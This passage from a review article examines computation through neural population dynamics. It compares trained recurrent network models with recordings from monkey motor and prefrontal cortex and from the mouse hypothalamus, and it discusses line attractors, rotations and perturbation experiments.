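This is good evidence that the rats differ in how much they use direct input modulation. It does not show which of the two slower mechanisms they use, because both produce the same gradual effect and the selection vector cannot be observed directly in a brain. If the rats do differ, an average over several animals could describe a mechanism that none of them uses. The puzzling color signals in monkey F may reflect a similar individual difference.

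This analysis assumes a line attractor, though the successful prediction supports that assumption. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues, in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, did not assume one when they studied monkeys judging the main color of a checkerboard. They modeled the decision as a ball rolling on a landscape and inferred the landscape's shape from the spikes. The landscape sloped smoothly down toward the correct choice but had a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. Constant evidence acting on a plain line attractor would produce the slope without the barrier. But they studied a different task and brain area, so their result does not refute the line attractor in prefrontal cortex.

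### Differences between trained networks

A modeler has to choose a type of RNN, its size and many other settings before training. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested how much these choices matter. They combined four types of RNN with three sizes, four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and two activation functions, which convert a unit's total input into its output. They trained each combination from 30 random starting points, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks.

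The tasks were three-bit memory, producing sine waves, and adding up one of two noisy inputs, depending on context. In all three, the shapes of the trajectories varied with the type of RNN and the activation function, but the arrangement of fixed points was much more consistent. Nearly all the memory networks had the same pattern of attractors and saddle points, and the sine-wave networks had one fixed point for each frequency.

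The context task was a partial exception. Every type of RNN developed approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of fixed points along them depended on the activation function. The simplest type stored the evidence along a single direction in state space, while the more elaborate types spread it over many.

Tolmachev and Engel found that the activation function can change the mechanism as well. They trained networks on the color-or-motion task with three common functions:

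- ReLU, which outputs zero for negative input and rises in proportion to positive input
- sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1
- tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1

They trained 100 networks with each function, and another 100 in which every unit had to be purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, as most neurons are. They then analyzed the best 50 of each set.

The ReLU and sigmoid networks inhibited the irrelevant input, as in the latent circuit described above. In the tanh networks, the context pushed the units carrying the irrelevant input onto the flat top of the tanh curve, where further input hardly changes their output. An irrelevant input stronger than any used in training should therefore overcome the inhibition in the ReLU and sigmoid networks but have no effect on the tanh networks, and simulations confirmed both predictions.

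People are more like the ReLU and sigmoid networks in this respect. In the Stroop effect, for example, they make more errors naming a word's ink color when the word spells a different color. Tolmachev and Engel conclude that tanh may be a poor choice for modeling brains, partly for this reason and partly because tanh units can have negative firing rates. This matters for the work in the two reviews because Sussillo and Barak's networks used tanh.

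### Hypotheses from single-task and multitask networks

The usual defense, in line with Sussillo's 2014 review, is that a trained network provides a hypothesis, not a proof. His collaborator William Newsome took the same position in a 2013 talk, before the prefrontal study appeared. He said the question was now whether the brain really works this way, "because we don't know" (reported by lmunoz, 2013, for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society).

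By that standard, the 2013 network succeeded, because it suggested a mechanism that researchers had not considered for this problem, and later work derived measurable predictions from it. But training is still biased toward some solutions. If it strongly favors one, training many networks may only produce the same hypothesis repeatedly. Pagan and colleagues used algebra to find the alternatives, most of which training alone would probably have missed.

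The tasks are another source of bias. Vyas and colleagues admit that a network trained on one task is "certainly a poor approximation" to a brain that can perform many. They cite a 2019 study in which Yang and others trained a single network on 20 tasks. The study found that groups of units specialized in particular operations, which the network combined differently for different tasks.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined the dynamics behind this specialization in networks trained on up to 15 tasks. In one pair of tasks, the network had to remember a direction and then respond either in that direction or the opposite one. It used the same ring attractor for both tasks, a loop of fixed points that stores a direction much as a line attractor stores an amount.

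To decide whether two tasks shared a fixed point, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the task input from one task's setting to the other's and tracked the fixed point. If it moved smoothly all the way, they counted it as shared. A break in the path is less conclusive, because the fixed point might have moved smoothly along a different route between the two inputs.

The researchers call these reusable patterns dynamical motifs. Networks nearly ten times larger and trained without noise still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. Similar groups of tasks used similar activity across 48 combinations of settings. Motifs also explained the effects of damage. When the researchers silenced a cluster of units involved in delayed responses, performance fell only on tasks that required one.

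Networks trained on many tasks consistently reused fixed points, but the arrangement of those points differed from network to network, so the training did not produce a unique solution. A motif such as a ring attractor may therefore be a safer prediction about the brain than the full layout of any one network.

### Checking a proposed mechanism

Before proposing a mechanism for the brain, a modeler can train many networks from different starting weights and vary the type of RNN, the activation function and the penalties. A feature that appears in only some of the networks probably reflects the modeler's choices. Maheswaranathan and colleagues argue that a feature common to all of them reflects the task, so it should also appear in brains that perform the task. Pagan and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because the common feature may come from the training method. A stronger check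 is to try to build a network that performs the task without the feature.

The modeler also needs to compare the networks' dynamics directly. Canonical correlation analysis, a popular alternative, finds the linear transformations that make two networks' activity match as closely as possible. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied a version of it to the context task, some untrained networks matched trained ones better than trained networks with different activation functions matched each other. A high score can therefore reflect a shared design more than a shared computation, and any such comparison should include untrained networks as a control.

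For the memory task, they compared networks by the connections between their fixed points. They started each network 100 times from states just beside every fixed point and recorded where it ended up, to map the routes from one fixed point to another. The comparison works only for networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the rest, fewer than 10 percent of the total. The map also doesn't show where the fixed points lie in state space. Tolmachev and Engel warn that two networks could have identical maps and still use different circuits.

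The most informative check is to find an input that the candidate mechanisms respond to differently, such as the brief pulses in the rat study or the unusually strong irrelevant inputs in the activation-function study. Experimenters can present such inputs to both animals and networks. They should analyze each animal separately before averaging.

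## Testing the predictions in the brain

CTD's most detailed predictions are about reaching. Preparation should put the population in an initial condition suited to the coming movement, without moving the arm. The movement should then unfold as the population evolves from that state.

### Preparation as an initial condition

To separate preparation from movement, experimenters show a monkey a target but make it wait for a "go" cue before reaching. During the delay, neurons in motor cortex and the neighboring premotor cortex fire at rates that depend on the direction, distance and speed of the coming reach. This activity helps the monkey react quickly. Vyas and colleagues report that monkeys react faster when they have had longer to prepare, and more slowly when experimenters apply electrical pulses to the area during the delay.

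In an older explanation, preparatory activity is a weaker version of movement activity that brings neurons closer to the threshold for moving. If so, a neuron that prefers leftward reaches during preparation should also prefer them during movement. In 2010 Churchland, Shenoy and others found only a limited correlation between the two preferences. That fits CTD better, because an initial condition need not resemble the activity that follows it.

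The hypothesis also predicts how animals adapt. Suppose the experimenter rotates the cursor's motion 45 degrees counterclockwise from the hand's. The monkey can still hit the target by preparing a reach 45 degrees clockwise of it, with no change to the dynamics. Vyas and others found in 2018 that the preparatory state shifted this way over many trials, along with the monkeys' behavior.

In a 2020 experiment, researchers disrupted the preparatory state with electrical pulses. The reach on that trial did not change, but the monkeys learned less from their errors on later trials. The unchanged reach is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which disturbing the initial condition should disturb the reach, unless the neural population recovers before the movement begins.

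### Preparing without moving

Many of the same neurons are active during preparation and movement, so something must keep the arm still during the delay. Inhibitory neurons might block the output, but Kaufman and others found no bias toward inhibitory cells during preparation.

CTD explains the stillness with the null space, the set of activity patterns in one area that have no direct effect on the area or muscles it drives. Suppose a muscle responds to n₁ + n₂, the sum of the changes in two neurons' firing rates. The pattern (1, −1) has no effect on the muscle, however active the neurons are. The pattern (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which produces a response of 4, and (1, −1), which produces none. In general, if the downstream activity is y = Ax, the null space contains every x for which Ax = 0. When many neurons drive a few muscles, most dimensions of the neural activity are in the null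 space.

Two studies, in 2014 and 2016, found that activity in monkeys' motor cortex occupied mainly null directions during preparation and mainly output directions during movement. The researchers had to infer which directions drive the muscles. Stavisky and others avoided that problem in 2017 by using a brain-machine interface, for which the experimenters choose A. When the cursor went off course, error signals appeared first in the null space, before the monkeys corrected the cursor.

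### Rotations during movement

After the go cue, the largest change in population activity is the same for every reach and reflects only the timing of the movement. This change appears to move the neural state from the region used for preparation to one where the state rotates. Churchland, Shenoy and others reported these rotations in 2012.

They detected them with a method called jPCA, which reduces the recordings to a few dimensions, typically six, and fits the equation dx/dt = Mx. The matrix M must be skew-symmetric, which means that M_ij = −M_ji. In two dimensions this gives

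x₁' = ωx₂

x₂' = −ωx₁

The eigenvalues are ±iω, so the state can only circle the origin at a constant distance. The R² of the fit measures how much of the population's change over time can be explained by pure rotation.

Rotation would be useful because the rotation in each plane supplies a sine wave and a cosine wave. Weighted sums of a few such waves, at different frequencies, can approximate the complicated signals that muscles need. The initial condition sets the size and phase of each wave, and so determines the movement. On this account, a neuron's firing during a reach need not match the hand's velocity or any muscle's activity.

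### A network trained to drive muscles

Many patterns of neural activity other than rotations could drive the muscles just as well. To find out why rotations dominate, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues trained RNNs to produce the muscle activity of two monkeys making 27 different reaches (*A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution for the production of muscle activity*, 2015). Each network received a constant input specifying the reach, derived from the monkeys' preparatory activity, and a "hold" signal whose release started the movement. The researchers did not train the networks to match the monkeys' neural activity during the movement.

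For each monkey, they trained one network with penalties that favored simple dynamics and one without. Both kinds reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with an error of 7 percent for one monkey and 3 percent for the other. Only the simple networks closely resembled the recordings, as the results for monkey J show:

| | Recorded neurons | Simple network | Network without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
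| R² of pure rotation | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Rotation frequencies (cycles per second) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |

The researchers also used canonical correlation analysis to compare the models with the recordings. Across the ten best-matching patterns, the average correlation was 0.74 for the simple network and between 0.49 and 0.59 for the network without penalties, an untrained control network and two models whose units represented quantities such as hand velocity.

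In the simple network, releasing the hold signal created a single fixed point, and the state rotated around it in the same direction for every reach. The network without penalties had a very large number of approximate fixed points. So a network could produce the right muscle activity without resembling motor cortex. Sussillo and colleagues suggest that cortical activity rotates because rotation is a simple way to generate the commands. But the group chose the penalties and already knew about the rotations in monkeys.

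In a later study, *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies*, researchers trained monkeys to perform a cycling task at different speeds and trained networks to generate the same muscle activity. The networks consistently arrived at one form of solution, which the researchers used to make predictions about motor cortex. The networks' activity accounted for the recorded responses of single neurons better than muscle activity did.

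### What the rotations are evidence of

Lebedev and others objected in 2019 that rotations can appear without the kind of dynamics CTD proposes. If neurons fire one after another, the population state moves out along one neuron's axis and then swings toward the next neuron's, which can look like a rotation.

Vyas and colleagues reply that rotations made this way do not look like those in the recordings. Neurons in motor cortex also often have several peaks of activity, or peak at different times for different reaches, which a fixed sequence cannot explain. Complex responses do not always produce rotations either. Neurons in the supplementary motor area, which sends signals to motor cortex, have complex responses, and so do the muscles, but neither shows rotations. Finally, in a statistical test, the recordings have more dynamical structure than artificial data with the same simple correlations.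 Together these replies make it unlikely that the rotations are an artifact, but they do not show that motor cortex generates them by itself.

Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, tested sensory feedback as another possible source of rotations. They trained a network to control a simulated two-joint, six-muscle arm and return it to its place whenever a load pushed it away. The network received sensory feedback from the arm after a 50-millisecond delay. A purely rotational model fit the network's activity with an R² of 0.55, compared with a median of 0.27 for artificial data with matching correlations. Rotations also appeared when they removed all the network's recurrent connections, leaving feedback from the arm as the only loop.

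Motor cortex also showed rotations in monkeys performing a similar task, with an R² of 0.41 for 553 neurons. Somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, showed rotations both in this task and during reaching.

Sussillo and colleagues had already given a partial answer in 2015. Activity in motor cortex leads the hand's motion by about 150 milliseconds, and feedback takes more than 50 milliseconds to affect cortex in a way that reflects the current goal, so feedback from the movement cannot shape roughly the first 200 milliseconds of activity. They also found that adding feedback to their network did not change its solution. These findings support the explanation based on internal dynamics early in a reach, though other brain areas could still supply the signals. An arm and the network controlling it also form a dynamical system, so Kalidindi and colleagues' result is compatible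 with CTD in the broad sense. But their result does mean that rotations alone are poor evidence about the connections inside motor cortex.

### Input from outside motor cortex

In the strongest version of the reaching account, the input u is negligible once a movement starts, and motor cortex runs by itself. In 2020 Sauerbrei and others showed that during dexterous movement, motor cortex needs continuous input from the thalamus, which relays signals to cortex. Vyas and colleagues accept the finding and say that future work must separate the contributions of input and local dynamics. The thalamus might supply the detailed pattern, or it might supply a steadier drive that lets the cortex generate the pattern. CTD allows for either, but local dynamics would explain much less if the thalamus supplied the detailed pattern.

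Recordings during grasping suggest that the balance differs between movements. In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues recorded from monkeys that kept their arms still while a robot presented objects for them to grasp. They analyzed only the activity before the hand touched the object. Rotations were weak or absent, and the population state predicted how it would change next much less accurately than during reaching.

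Because jPCA might miss more complicated dynamics, the researchers also used LFADS, the data-based model that estimates firing rates by assuming that a dynamical system produced them. If that assumption is right, LFADS should improve estimates of the animal's joint angles from its neural activity. It raised the R² from 0.57 to 0.93 for reaching but offered minimal improvement for grasping, with R² values of 0.46 and 0.37.

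Another test measured tangling, which is high when the population passes through nearly the same state at different times but moves off in different directions. This should rarely happen in a smooth flow field without changing inputs. During reaching, activity in motor cortex was much less tangled than the motion of the arm. During grasping, it was at least as tangled as the motion of the hand, and about as tangled as activity in somatosensory cortex.

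Suresh and colleagues suggest that grasping may depend more on outside input, though they cannot exclude dynamics in far more dimensions than they could measure. Their result partly supports the case for rotations, because it confirms the analysis does not find them in every recording from motor cortex. But it also means that the reaching account does not describe motor cortex in general.

Outside input may matter even when people move a cursor without moving their bodies. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied two people who had lost control of their hands through spinal cord injuries. Electrodes in motor cortex let them control a cursor by attempting to move. The researchers varied how far the cursor moved for a given amount of neural activity to produce short movements, which averaged 0.43 seconds for one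 participant and 0.79 seconds for the other, and sustained movements of about 2 seconds.

Short and sustained movements in the same direction began from similar states, but the activity then followed different courses, so the initial condition alone did not determine the trajectory. During the sustained movements, the population's activity changed quickly at the start, then slowed by about 92 percent and stayed nearly constant until the cursor arrived. This steady activity differed from the activity at rest, so the participants had not simply stopped trying.

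Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to sustained input from outside motor cortex. An attractor within motor cortex could also hold the activity steady, but something must still end that activity when the cursor reaches the target, and the participants relied on vision to know when that happened. Their task also differed from natural reaching because they felt no limb movement and the computer partly assisted the short movements.

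### Asking monkeys to reverse their neural activity

All these studies compare recorded activity with a prediction. A stronger test is to try to make the population do something that its dynamics should prevent. In a flow field, each state has one arrow, so a population that normally moves from A to B should not be able to retrace the same states from B to A unless its input changes.

Oby and colleagues tested this with a brain-machine interface in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), rhesus monkeys watched a cursor that showed their own neural activity in real time. The researchers identified the natural sequences of activity in motor cortex, then challenged the monkeys to move the cursor along paths that required different sequences, including a natural sequence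 in reverse. Even with this feedback and rewards for success, the monkeys could not reverse the sequence. Pecchia, in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, quotes Byron Yu, one of the senior researchers, as saying that the sequences are obligatory "on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

The time limit matters because longer practice loosened a similar constraint in earlier experiments. In 2014, monkeys learned within hours to control a cursor when this required only combinations of neural activity within their usual low-dimensional space, but they struggled with combinations outside it. In 2019, Oby and others showed that monkeys could learn some of the outside combinations over several days. The order of activity may also change with enough training.

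The 2025 result is good evidence that the sequences reflect a real constraint and not just a habit that the monkeys could drop when it stopped helping them. It does not show where the constraint comes from. Connections within motor cortex could impose it, but so could input from other areas that cannot easily change what they send.

It also does not show that the sequences compute anything. A pendulum's path is constrained too, but that is not evidence that the pendulum is solving a problem. To support the claim about computation, researchers would also need to show that the sequence turns a particular question into the answer the animal uses. Orsborn (2025) is suitably cautious in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, concluding that the dynamics "may both reflect and constrain" how the brain computes.

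### Stimulating the population directly

Oby and colleagues changed what the monkeys had to do, but did not push their neurons into new states. Some experiments on mice had pushed neurons into new states before the 2020 review. In a 2019 experiment, activity in a frontal area moved toward one of two fixed points while the mouse waited to respond. After researchers disturbed the neurons with light, the activity usually returned to the same fixed point, but occasionally it moved to the other and the mouse made the wrong response. Vyas and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence for separate attractors, one for each planned movement.

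O’Shea, Duncker and colleagues, in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, a preprint from December 2022, did a similar kind of experiment in the motor and premotor cortex of two reaching monkeys. They compared three possibilities:

- A reservoir network can generate many patterns at once, so a push in almost any direction should set off complex, lasting activity.
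- A subspace network does its work in a few directions. Pushes that affect those directions should have lasting effects, and others should fade.
- A path-following network goes where outside input sends it, so every push should fade quickly.

The researchers made neurons sensitive to light and stimulated them with it for 200 milliseconds at a time. This moved the population state farther than the greatest distance between any two states in normal reaching, but the effect faded rapidly once the light went off, and the reaches did not change. This is strong evidence against a reservoir. Electrical stimulation had longer-lasting effects and altered some reaches, which is evidence against path-following. Only the subspace network fits both results.

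However, the light had pushed the state far in the directions along which activity normally varies during reaching, where a disturbance should have lasted. The disturbance could still fade, just as an irrelevant pulse in the two-variable model of the color-or-motion task moves the state along the line attractor only temporarily. So the directions in which activity varies are not always those in which a push has a lasting effect.

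O'Shea and colleagues first fitted a linear model only to normal reaches, and it wrongly predicted a slow recovery. The model reproduced the fast recovery only after they included the stimulated trials in the fit. The normal recordings had not contained enough information to identify the dynamics, which is a serious concern for data-based models.

The researchers conclude that a self-contained system shapes the activity, and that stimulation alters a reach only to the extent that it changes the state within the important subspace. Their evidence for the link to behavior is a correlation across electrical stimulations, which they could not aim at chosen directions. The need for input from the thalamus is also hard to reconcile with a self-contained system. Stimulated neurons in cortex can affect other areas, which may send signals back, and it would be hard to distinguish such a loop from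 local dynamics using recordings from motor cortex alone.

The most precise test so far comes from the hypothalamus, a deep brain region that helps control innate behavior. *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* had modeled recordings from male mice and found a line attractor along which the position of the neural activity tracked how aggressive the animal was. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) set out to move the activity along that line and off it. To do this, they had to hold the mice's heads still under a microscope, which prevented the mice from fighting. But similar dynamics appeared when the mice watched other mice fight, and about 70 percent of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same during fighting and watching.

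A model fitted to each mouse's activity identified neurons that contributed to the line and others that contributed to a faster direction at right angles to it. After removing the fighting mice, the researchers used light to activate five chosen neurons at a time, in 2-second pulses separated by 20 seconds.

When researchers activated line neurons in eight mice, each pulse moved the state farther along the line, and much of the movement remained when the next pulse arrived. The effect leveled off after the third pulse, so the line has a limited length. When they activated neurons for the fast direction in seven mice, the state left the line and then returned close to where it had been. If activating line neurons had already moved the state, it returned to the new position, not the original one. A line attractor should behave this way. Activating randomly chosen neurons had neither effect.

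Line neurons that the researchers had not targeted also accumulated the pulses, even after the analysis excluded all cells within 50 micrometers of a target. The memory is therefore not confined to the stimulated cells. Mice with stronger connections among these neurons had more stable line attractors.

The experiment provides direct evidence that a line attractor exists in a mammal's brain. It is weaker evidence for the line attractors that Mante and colleagues proposed in prefrontal cortex, a very different area. It also did not show what the stored quantity does for the animal, because the stimulation caused no obvious change in the mice's behavior. Earlier experiments had provoked attacks by reactivating neurons in the same part of the hypothalamus, but those neurons may not have been the ones that form the line attractor.
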